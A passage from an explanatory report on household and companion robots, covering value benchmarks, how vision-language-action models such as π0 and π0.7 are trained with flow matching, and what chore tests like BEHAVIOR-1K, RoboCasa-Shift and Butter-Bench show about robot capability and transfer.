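4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic filters and a human reviewer then removed faulty examples.

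This left 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions. Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input, first asking each for the most appropriate action. They ranked values with a formula that gives each value a score *s* and assumes that

P(model prefers value A to value B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

The models scored high on safety and on accommodation, which means fitting in with people's routines. Most scored low on privacy, which is a problem for companion robots because people will confide in them.

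The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When the instruction conflicted with a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Recognising which value an action served helped only slightly. If a householder told a robot running one of these models to put her privacy first, it might well behave as it did before.

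All ten models were small, with about two to eight billion parameters, so the scores may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Further training on RobotValues raised one two-billion-parameter model's score on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, but its score on a separate test of values rose only from 48% to 53.5%. This suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the benchmark. Language models wrote both the scenes and the labels, and no scene requires knowledge of the household beyond a picture and a short description.

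### A stricter test of social understanding

A companion robot's main advantage over a stranger should be that it knows the household. Testers could measure this by placing robots in 30 homes for a year and asking each robot every week to make predictions about the people there. Will Ruth go to choir on Thursday? Is she avoiding her brother's calls because she is angry or because she is tired? Residents would privately record the correct answers.

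Each prediction would be a probability, and testers could score it as

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that gives an 80% chance that Ruth will skip choir scores 0.04 if she does and 0.64 if she goes. Low scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

The test would also need a control as good as the switched-off seal. An identical robot whose memory the testers erase every week would show how much a robot can guess from general knowledge about widows and choirs. If the first robot is learning about Ruth, the gap between the two robots' performance should grow over the months. A home aide who spends a similar amount of time in her home could provide the human standard.

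Timing needs a separate score that counts both unwelcome interruptions and moments when the robot should have spoken but didn't. If it counted only interruptions, a silent robot would get full marks. Butter-Bench, a benchmark for robots doing an office errand, includes social items such as waiting for someone to confirm a delivery, but these take minutes. To test how the robot handles confidences, residents could agree in advance which secrets it should keep and which it should report. Visitors could then try to coax the harmless ones out of it.

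### What is left after language models

Language models can probably already handle most of the conversation that companion robots need. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Broadbent and colleagues wrote in 2024 that talking to ElliQ felt less natural than talking to a person. Better speech software could narrow that gap without any advance in robotics. Researchers could check how much remains by repeating the BOCCO emo trial with a language model writing the replies that half the participants receive.

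A robot that only chats well is weak evidence of anything new. Long-term memory would be more impressive, though a phone app could demonstrate it just as well. Accurate inferences about a household after three years would be evidence of progress toward general AI, but the companion robot's body might have contributed little to them.

Judging when to speak depends more on being in the room. Most chatbots wait for someone to type, while a companion robot has to decide whether a quiet person is content or unhappy, using posture, footsteps and what happened earlier in the day. ElliQ, a tabletop robot, attempts this, and complaints suggest that it often misjudges the person's mood.

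Touch is the part of companionship that most clearly needs a robot. When Georgeann Krell, a recently widowed New Yorker, accepts a hug from ElliQ, hearts appear on its screen. PARO, a robotic seal, offers physical contact, but the person has to hold it, and it was about as comforting when switched off. A robot would demonstrate a new capability if it could safely put a hand on someone's shoulder and tell when they would rather it didn't.

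## How household robots are trained

Engineers once programmed most robot movements by hand. Companies that build household robots now mostly train neural networks on examples. A company can train its robot on many homes, objects and chores and then test it on something new, or it can collect hours of practice on the exact chore it plans to film. A video of a robot folding a shirt looks the same either way, but it is much better evidence of general capability if the robot never practiced on shirts.

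### From demonstrations to movements

The network is usually a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works on these models and related systems. Training typically goes through five steps:

1. **Demonstration.** A person teleoperates the robot through a task, such as putting plates in a sink, again and again. A computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands.
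2. **Learning to imitate.** Engineers take a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can already tell a plate from a chopping board. They train it further to predict the demonstrator's next commands from the images and the instruction.
3. **Moving in chunks.** The network outputs a short run of commands at once, called an action chunk. In π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, a chunk is 50 commands, which is one second of movement at the model's top rate. Predicting chunks reduces the build-up of small errors.
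4. **Splitting up the chore.** A higher level turns "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "pick up the plate". Some robots use a separate model for this, and others use the same network for both jobs.
5. **Practice and correction.** The robot attempts the chore, people take over or mark its mistakes, and engineers train the network again with the new data.

The last step can make a robot more specialised as well as more reliable. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies adapt its models. Its partners ran into problems such as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop. They handled each in much the same way, by collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it, and using the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, a company called Almond had a robot smoothing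 the edges of parts for its own assembly. This shows that the model can learn one job quickly, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do without that practice.

Humanoids also need to stay upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a separate, much smaller network for balance and whole-body movement, trained in simulation on over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. How gracefully a humanoid walks to the dishwasher is therefore almost no evidence of how well the other network decides where to put a plate.

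Most vision-language-action models also use only the robot's current observations. Kadam and Parsa explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process and can lead a network to rely on misleading cues. Without added memory, a robot that has just closed a cupboard has no record of what is inside.

### Flow matching

A robot can often do the same task in more than one way. Suppose half the demonstrators reached round the left of a jug to pick up a cup, and half went round the right. A network trained to give one best guess might average the two routes and drive the arm into the jug. *Flow matching* avoids this by starting with random numbers and turning them, in small steps, into one plausible movement. Different starting numbers can lead to different routes.

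Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, train their network by mixing each demonstrated chunk with random noise:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture X and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. Training adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = average of ‖v_θ(X, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The symbols mean the following:

- **A** is the demonstrated chunk, a list of 50 commands, each with a number for every part the robot can move.
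- **ε** is a list of random numbers of the same length.
- **τ** sets the mixture. At τ = 0, X is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration.
- **o** is the observation, made up of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles.
- **v_θ(X, o)** is the network's output, and **θ** stands for the network's adjustable weights.
- **‖…‖²** adds up the squared errors. The average runs over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

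(The π0 paper prints the target as ε − A, but its own rule for generating movements works only with the sign used here.)

For a single joint, suppose the demonstrated command is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that rate until τ reaches 1 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the demonstrated command.

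In use there is no demonstration to mix in. The software starts with pure noise and repeats the following rule ten times:

new X = X + 0.1 × v_θ(X, o)

The final X is the chunk that the robot carries out. Producing it takes about 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa. The repeated steps still add delay, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise.

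L(θ) measures only how closely the robot's actions match the demonstrator's, not whether the plate reached the sink. A robot can therefore imitate well and still fail in situations that careful demonstrators never got into. For this reason, the π0 team first trained on about 10,000 hours of varied demonstrations, including lower-quality ones with mistakes and recoveries, and then on a smaller set of good ones.

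### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether such a model could clean homes that were absent from its training. The researchers work at Physical Intelligence, so the company was testing its own product, though the paper describes the tests in unusual detail.

The robots had wheels, two arms with simple grippers, and four cameras. Their data covered about 400 hours of housework in about 100 homes, but made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, captioned images and questions from the web, and written labels that divided chores into steps. In the second stage, the team added examples in which people talked the robot through a chore one step at a time.

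The two stages used the same overall formula:

total loss = text loss + α × flow-matching loss

In the first stage, α was 0. The software converted movements into tokens, the units language models use to handle text, and the network learned to predict the next token. In the second stage, α was 10, so the network also learned to produce smooth movements by flow matching.

The team scored four chores by awarding points for parts of each. They also retrained the model without some of its data to find out what each chore depended on.

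| Chore | How the robot earned points | Effect of removing data |
|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | One each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer | Much worse without other robots' data or without web data |
| Put four dishes in a sink | One for each dish picked up and one for each dish placed | Worse without other robots' data; web data mattered little |
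| Put laundry in a basket | One each for picking it up, getting it into or onto the basket, and getting it fully inside | Worse without other robots' data; less affected by other changes |
| Make a bed | Three for the blanket and two pillows, and two more for neatness | Worse without other robots' data; less affected by other changes |

Black and colleagues tested the first three chores in three real homes, ten times each, and report consistent success at about the level they had measured in mock rooms. But each score is an average share of points, so a robot that always put the item in the drawer but never closed the drawer would score 75% without once completing the chore. The team also left out cancelled runs, including some in which the robot broke down, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a household could rely on it.

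In the most informative experiment, the team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes, keeping the number of distinct examples the same, and tested them in mock homes. Scores generally rose with the number of homes. Because the amount of data stayed constant, the improvement must have come from the greater variety of homes.

They also trained a control model on data from the test homes, and it did about as well as the model trained on 104 other locations. If training on data from a home didn't help, the robot's remaining mistakes there were probably not due to the home being unfamiliar. But with about 40 trials per model, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Both models were also trained on data from other robots and the web. Versions without that broader training did significantly worse, even when they were trained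 on data from the test homes.

The robot had more trouble with new objects than with new homes. In another test, it had to pick a named object out of five, so guessing would succeed about 20% of the time. Performance rose with the number of training locations, but more slowly for kinds of object absent from the training data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. The web data helped a great deal with these unfamiliar objects, which suggests that knowledge from pictures and text can help a robot handle things no demonstrator has shown it.

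The team also let an expert choose each step while the robot controlled the movements. The full model did slightly better choosing its own steps than following the expert's. So better planning would probably not have helped much with these short, familiar chores, and the main limit was carrying out the steps. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, did worst of all the planners.

Many of the failures were physical. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with opening some cabinets, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. All four chores were in the training data, so the tests showed that π0.5 could transfer to new homes and objects but didn't test transfer to new chores.

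### Learning from attempts and from coaching

Physical Intelligence's next models addressed two of these limits. The first was imitation. As Kadam and Parsa describe it, π*0.6, released in November 2025, learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and moments when an expert took over. A second network estimated how well the robot was doing, so that engineers could compute

advantage = how an action turned out − how well the robot was expected to do

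The main model learned to associate actions with their advantage, meaning how much better they were than expected, and engineers could then prompt it to produce the better ones. The company reports that on its hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The gains are large, but they came from practising particular tasks.

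The second limit was the need for that practice. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned from very mixed data, including failures and videos of people. Training on good and bad examples without telling them apart would teach a network to behave like an average of them, so the team labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, they ask the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. An instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so another network generates images of what the cameras should show a few moments later.

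Physical Intelligence says that π0.7 matches its earlier specialist models at laundry, espresso and box building without further training on each task. It also reports that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms on which nobody had collected folding data, though the model had already learned to fold laundry on other robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the arms succeeded 80% of the time, about as well as expert teleoperators did when they first tried the task with the same arms. Transfer between robots is valuable because a company doesn't have to start again with every new one.

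The most disputed claim concerns a supposedly new chore, putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when people guided it. The robot could therefore make the movements but could not work out what to do. By contrast, having an expert choose the steps had not improved π0.5's performance on familiar chores. Exame adds that π0.7 still couldn't make toast from start to finish after a single command.

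The chore may not have been entirely new to the model, either. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings of its robots closing an air fryer, along with some examples in a public dataset. In the public recordings, The Decoder found a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task. The company considers those recordings quite different from its experiment but concedes that, with so much data, it can hardly be certain which tasks are new. Repeating the test with a model trained without any air fryer examples would answer the question, but retraining a large model for one experiment is expensive.

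### Broad training compared with drilling

In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute made a more careful comparison between a model it had trained on nearly 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks and models that had each learned only one task. The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, in random order. The people running the real trials didn't know which model was in control, because they might otherwise have made the task easier for the model they favoured, for example by placing a cup more conveniently.

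Broad training helped, particularly when conditions differed from those in the demonstrations. After further practice on a task, the broadly trained model generally did better than the single-task one, and it could learn some new tasks with a third to a fifth of the data. Without that further practice, the results were mixed, so as of 2025 broad training had reduced the need for task-specific practice but not eliminated it. Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 has since gone further, but nobody has published a blind comparison of that size for it.

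*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a much larger effort by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. People recorded over 100,000 hours of everyday tasks using handheld grippers with cameras, so they didn't need a robot. A separate AI model labelled all the recordings in about two weeks. Xiaomi trained its robot-control model on this data, then on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to adapt it to robot bodies.

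Xiaomi measured the effect of the handheld data by testing four chores in places that were not in the training data: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. Because computing power was limited, these tests used at most about 20,000 hours of the handheld data.

| Handheld data used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
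| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The robots had practised all four chores elsewhere, so this test again measured transfer to new places and objects. In a separate test, Xiaomi gave the model an average of less than ten hours of practice on each of four new tasks, such as refilling a printer. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, a competitor's model, after the same practice. However, Xiaomi ran only ten trials per task and tuned π0.5 itself. In a simulated kitchen, the model completed 57% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on but only 32% of new combinations.

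The amount of data needed to reach the reliability a household would want depends almost entirely on how one extends the trend in the table. The last doubling of data raised the success rate from 69% to 75%. If every further doubling added another six percentage points, the model would reach 99% after about 320,000 hours, which Xiaomi could afford. But the last doubling also cut failures by about a fifth, and if each further doubling did the same, reaching 99% would take more than 600 million hours, or about 70,000 years of recording. Language models' errors have tended to fall in this second, slower way.

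Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, produces written reasoning between movements. Kadam and Parsa report that skills transfer between two different pairs of robot arms and a humanoid called Apollo. Google DeepMind attributes this to a method it calls Motion Transfer but doesn't describe how it works, so other researchers can't easily check the explanation.

### Whether more data will be enough

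Language models improved steadily as developers trained them on more text, and they became able to do many things nobody had specifically trained them to do. Many robotics companies expect the same from training robots on robot recordings and videos of people. Sceptics such as Brooks argue that text contains most of what a machine needs to learn to write, but a video of someone doing up a button doesn't record what their fingers felt.

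Recording people is far cheaper than teleoperating robots, so companies have a strong reason to hope that robots can learn from video. Figure reported its 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes for tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, adds that a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour succeeded only 9% of the time. If Figure's tests were fair, the data made a very large difference. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure also claims that its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone, and announces a partnership to collect more data with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes. However, navigating a room leaves much more margin for error than handling the objects in it.

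Results for handling objects are more modest. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T N1.5 model succeeded 15% of the time with ten new objects for which it had no robot demonstrations, compared with 0% for the previous version. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video helped only after a model had trained on enough varied robot data. This supports the comparison with language models by suggesting that some benefits appear only at scale. It also means that video can add to robot data but can't yet replace it.

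The objection about touch is plausible but hard to assess. The inputs to π0, π0.5 and π0.7 include camera images, joint positions and instructions, but no readings from touch sensors. Yet Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can fold laundry and peel vegetables, so cameras seem to be enough for more housework than one might expect. They are probably least adequate when the robot can't see what it is handling, such as keys at the bottom of a bag. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with touch readings and one without, and comparing them on such tasks. If the gap in performance stayed the same as both copies received more data, more video alone would be unlikely to close it.

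Another objection is that the physical world varies more than text does. A movement that works for one robot arm may be useless for another, whereas text is the same on any computer. Data from other robots helped in the experiments with π0.5 and π0.7, which weakens this objection, but variety in the surroundings is still a problem. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene, which suggests that the models had learned the scene along with the task. Kadam and Parsa also describe a small model that matched far larger ones through a carefully standardised training method, so some of the gains that companies credit to data may have come from better training.

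With more training data, robots have so far shown clear transfer to new homes and moderately good transfer to new objects. There is much less evidence about transfer to new chores, and the comparison with language models depends on it, because those models can do tasks that nobody demonstrated. Another thousand hours of data on dishes and towels won't necessarily help a robot descale a kettle. A developer could test this by excluding a whole family of chores, such as everything involving kettles, from the training data while increasing the rest tenfold. If the robot still got better at kettle chores without coaching, that would suggest that more robot data can bring transfer to undemonstrated tasks, as more text did for language models.

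## What chore tests and benchmarks show

Few tests of household robots use chores that were left out of the training data entirely. Most use a chore the robot has practised and change something else, such as the home, the position of the objects or the camera angle. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what was new to the robot.

### Epoch AI's grades

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assess 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. For each task they looked for the robot that did it best, humanoid or not, and considered its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They then gave the task one of five grades:

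- **Early research stage.** Robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab.** Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab.** Robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings.
- **Pilot deployment.** Robots do the task outside the laboratory, in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment.** Robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

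Six of the tasks are household chores, and none got above the middle grade.

| Chore | Grade, February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots have made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes from a few demonstrations |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A robot did the whole chore, but spilled water on the floor and poured it on leaves |
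| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots have loaded dishwashers, put things away and wiped surfaces, but no single robot has done all three |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has lifted the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
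| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robots have put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first attempt |

By contrast, picking up varied items in a warehouse got the top grade. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, and the shelves stay where they are.

The grades depend partly on how Rivière and Denain define each chore. A laundry robot may take ten times as long as a person and doesn't have to unbutton anything. A cooking robot has to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. Cooking would probably have received a better grade if the robot only had to make three rehearsed dishes, and laundry a worse one if the robot also had to learn to fold a new kind of garment.

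Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely demonstrate transfer, and advise readers not to assume it. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. For example, Physical Intelligence has shown a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Even for these two chores, nobody had tested some of the harder changes. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher in a new kitchen may still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or the plates have dried sauce on them.

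Later results support the two better grades more than they improve the others. Figure's trial in 30 homes new to the robot covered chores that robots could already do fairly well. Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with π0.7 is more relevant to cooking, but the robot needed coaching, and the task is a small part of making dinner.

### BEHAVIOR-1K

Epoch's grades are expert judgements, mostly about videos and company reports. A benchmark tests every robot on the same tasks with the same scoring, and the most ambitious one for housework comes from Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021) describes the first version, BEHAVIOR, which had 100 household activities in simulated homes. The researchers based their standards of success on how people did the same activities in virtual reality. They later surveyed people about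 what they wanted robots to do, and used the answers to help choose the 1,000 activities in BEHAVIOR-1K.

Each activity has a list of conditions that must hold at the end. A run is a full success only if the robot meets all of them. Otherwise it earns partial credit, known as the Q-score:

Q = conditions met / all conditions

Suppose a robot has to put five items of food in a fridge and shut the door. If it leaves out one item, its Q-score is 5/6, or 0.83, and most householders would be fairly content. It gets the same score if it puts everything in but leaves the door open, and the food spoils. The Q-score is useful for comparing weak robots, most of which would otherwise score zero, but full success is closer to what a household would pay for.

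Eighteen teams entered Stanford's 2025 competition on 50 of the activities. The winner, an independent team called the Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of its hidden test runs and had an average Q-score of 0.26, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). Four teams earned no credit.

The robot was physically capable of the chores, since people had teleoperated the same simulated robot through each one 200 times to provide training data. Difficulty in locating objects can't fully explain the failures either. In a separate track, software could get the exact position of every object from the simulator, and the best team there completed only 5.2% of its runs. Different teams entered the two tracks, so this comparison is loose. The Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge* mentions another likely cause, which is that the demonstrations included only successes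 and so didn't show how to recover from mistakes such as dropping a plate.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, compared the 12.4% with an average success rate of 89.4% for the best method on another benchmark, RLBench. In a typical RLBench task, a fixed arm opens a drawer or closes a jar. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations lasted more than six minutes on average, and the robot may have to cross several rooms, so small errors have longer to accumulate. The gap shows how much harder long chores are than short actions. Both benchmarks are simulations, although Ticong presents the contrast as one between the laboratory and the home. Neither number measures how robots perform in real houses.

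### From 12% to 41% in a year

The 12.4% figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in the 2026 competition and compares the two years' rules.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated houses | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations per chore | 200 | 200 |
| Hidden test runs per chore | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit | Twice the average human time | 1.5 times the average human time |
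| Full success | 12.4% (winner) | 41.2% (runner-up) |
| Average Q-score | 0.26 (winner) | 0.615 (runner-up) |

Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit, so the winner's Q-score must have been at least as high as the runner-up's.

Easier chores explain little of this improvement. The Robot Learning Collective entered again and finished ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's scores on old and new chores. On the original 50, its trained model's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite the shorter time limit. The model averaged 0.392 over all 100 chores, which implies about 0.41 on the 50 new ones, so the new chores were only slightly easier for this model. The team had concluded that its 2025 model needed more training, and it spent most of its effort in 2026 training the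 model for longer.

These systems show very little transfer. Stanford's *2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2025) specifies that only the positions of the relevant objects and the robot's starting position vary between runs. In 2026, teams again had 200 demonstrations of every chore in the test. The Robot Learning Collective's model uses a learned code for each of the 100 chores instead of text instructions, so nobody could assign it another chore without retraining it.

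The runner-up's model does take written instructions, and it started from broader training. It is a "world action model", which learns both how to move and what its cameras will show next. But the team then trained it on all 20,000 demonstrations and added separately trained parts for groups of similar chores and for picking, placing, opening and closing. The team also adjusted some controls chore by chore.

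Even planning is easier in this competition than it looks. A closed fridge looks much the same before and after the robot has put the food in, so both teams used software that estimates how far the chore has progressed. The Robot Learning Collective used notes attached to the demonstrations to divide the 100 chores into 413 stages, so its model has to identify the current stage but doesn't have to work out what the stages should be.

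Some scores also depend on settings unrelated to understanding. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a descendant of the 2025 winner's model on all 100 chores. Its Q-score fell by 0.16 when the robot carried out 13 commands instead of 26 before choosing its next movements. In a separate test, running at the demonstrators' speed instead of 1.3 times that speed lowered the score by 0.04, probably because the robot got through less of the chore before time ran out. But producing each movement from random noise in one step worked as well as using 20 steps.

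### A language model at the controls

The 2026 result most relevant to general capability came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Larchenko and colleagues gave it tools for looking around and moving the robot, and had it attempt 14 of the chores. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on these, compared with 0.108 for their trained model.

That gap exaggerates Astra's advantage, because the team chose chores on which Astra had already done better in trials. Astra also began each run from a saved practice session on the same chore. In a broader test that He and colleagues describe, an agent using Astra attempted all 100 chores once each and completed 37%. The developers scored the test themselves, and with only 100 runs, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 28% and 47%.

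Even so, a model that can also write software and answer questions about history did about as well at these chores as a specialist trained on 20,000 demonstrations. This is better evidence of general capability than a somewhat higher score from the specialist would be. It doesn't clearly show transfer to new chores, because the agent worked from notes its developers had drawn from the demonstrations.

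Astra was also slow, taking more than 400 minutes on average to prepare for a chore and carry it out, while a person steering the robot needed about six. The delay doesn't count against an agent in the simulator because, according to Stanford's *Evaluation and Rules*, the simulator advances only after the robot's software responds, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating during the wait.

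### What happens when the scene changes slightly

RoboCasa365 is a collection of 365 chores in simulated kitchens that researchers use to train and test robots. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how much a robot's success depends on details that a person would barely notice.

The researchers started with 16 chores that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model had trained on, and kept only those it could do at least 12 times out of 20. Four qualified: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. The model made coffee in two of ten attempts and never fetched toasted bread. Its average success rate over all 16 chores was about 40%, although the researchers stopped testing the worst ones after ten attempts. Two other models, SmolVLA and π0, succeeded so rarely that the researchers dropped them.

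GR00T N1.5 succeeded 73.8% of the time on the four chores it could do. The researchers then repeated every run, changing only one thing at a time and keeping even the model's random numbers the same.

| Change | Success, mild change | Success, medium change | Success, strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Main camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
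| Robot starts about 2, 5 or 10 cm out of place, and slightly turned | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blurred camera images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

The model coped well with dim light. It failed completely under the strongest blur, but that might also hamper a person. The effect of starting position is more revealing, because a cook who stood ten centimetres to the left would just reach a little further. The same change lowered the robot's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and by 55 points when it had to rinse the sink.

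Averages hide some of the robot's fragility, and many of its successes must have been narrow. When the camera turned by up to two degrees, the overall success rate stayed the same, but eight runs changed outcome, four in each direction. Dimming the light to 40% changed the outcome of 18 runs out of 80, again with almost no effect on the average.

Turning the camera is one of the smallest changes a transfer test could make, since the chore stays the same. Wang and colleagues studied one model on four chores in simulation, and they make no claim about stronger models or real kitchens. But the model did unusually well on those four chores, so its performance on a typical chore may be no more robust.

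### Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes 15 challenges for real robots that Benjie Holson posted in September 2025 as the Humanoid Olympic Games. They range from bronze-medal tasks, such as opening a door with a round knob, to gold-medal tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key or buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. Holson demonstrated the tasks himself. Using real robots avoids the difficulty of simulating how materials such as peanut butter feel.

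Holson expected robots to do some bronze tasks within a month or two and the silver and gold ones over the following six months. He thought the hardest would take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months, which led him to move up his forecast for home robots.

Holson had chosen tasks that he thought would require a sense of touch, greater precision or better hands. Physical Intelligence's robot has no force sensors, but it has a camera near its fingers and can apparently judge how hard it is pressing from how the knife bends and the bread squashes. Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The result further weakens the objection about touch, at least where the camera can see the point of contact.

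The result is much weaker evidence of transfer, because the robot reached its 52% average success rate only after practice on each task. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Holson warns that the robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. He estimates each step toward wider competence takes about ten times as much data.

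Holson's forecast went wrong much as early expectations about driving across a desert did. He picked tasks that seemed to need a new ability, but engineers found that an existing method was enough. He has since released a harder set, though harder tasks alone won't prevent this from happening again. Keeping the objects secret until the day of the test would help.

### Butter-Bench

Most of these tests combine thinking and moving, so a failure could be due to either. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) removes nearly all of the difficult movement by giving language models control of a small, armless wheeled robot, much like a robot vacuum. The model chooses actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending someone a message. Ordinary navigation software does the steering.

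The job is to deliver butter to someone in an office. The test divides it into five parts and also includes the whole errand. Each of six models attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks using the same controls, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
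| Work out which bag contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of any model, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Each model had only 30 runs, so Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 37%, amounts to a single run. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

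Some failures were social. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. Others were spatial. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to see a bag better, lost track of which way it was facing and gave up. It did best at planning routes, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because repeated failed attempts had let the robot drift around a corner. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

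Sharrock and colleagues note that robotics companies manage with much smaller language models than these because movement, rather than reasoning, limits what robots can do in current demonstrations. The π0.5 experiments were consistent with this. A weak planner would matter more on longer errands, where people move about and plans go wrong.

The 40% figure is for models from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Astra's results on BEHAVIOR suggest that language models have become much better at directing robots, though Butter-Bench's social tasks are very different from putting food in a fridge. More recently, the AI company Anthropic had language models supervise a trained robot model and step in when they predicted it would fail. Earlier language models made the robot model lose most of its usefulness. The best recent ones still make it slightly worse overall, but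 they help with tasks it can't do alone.

### Why the results disagree

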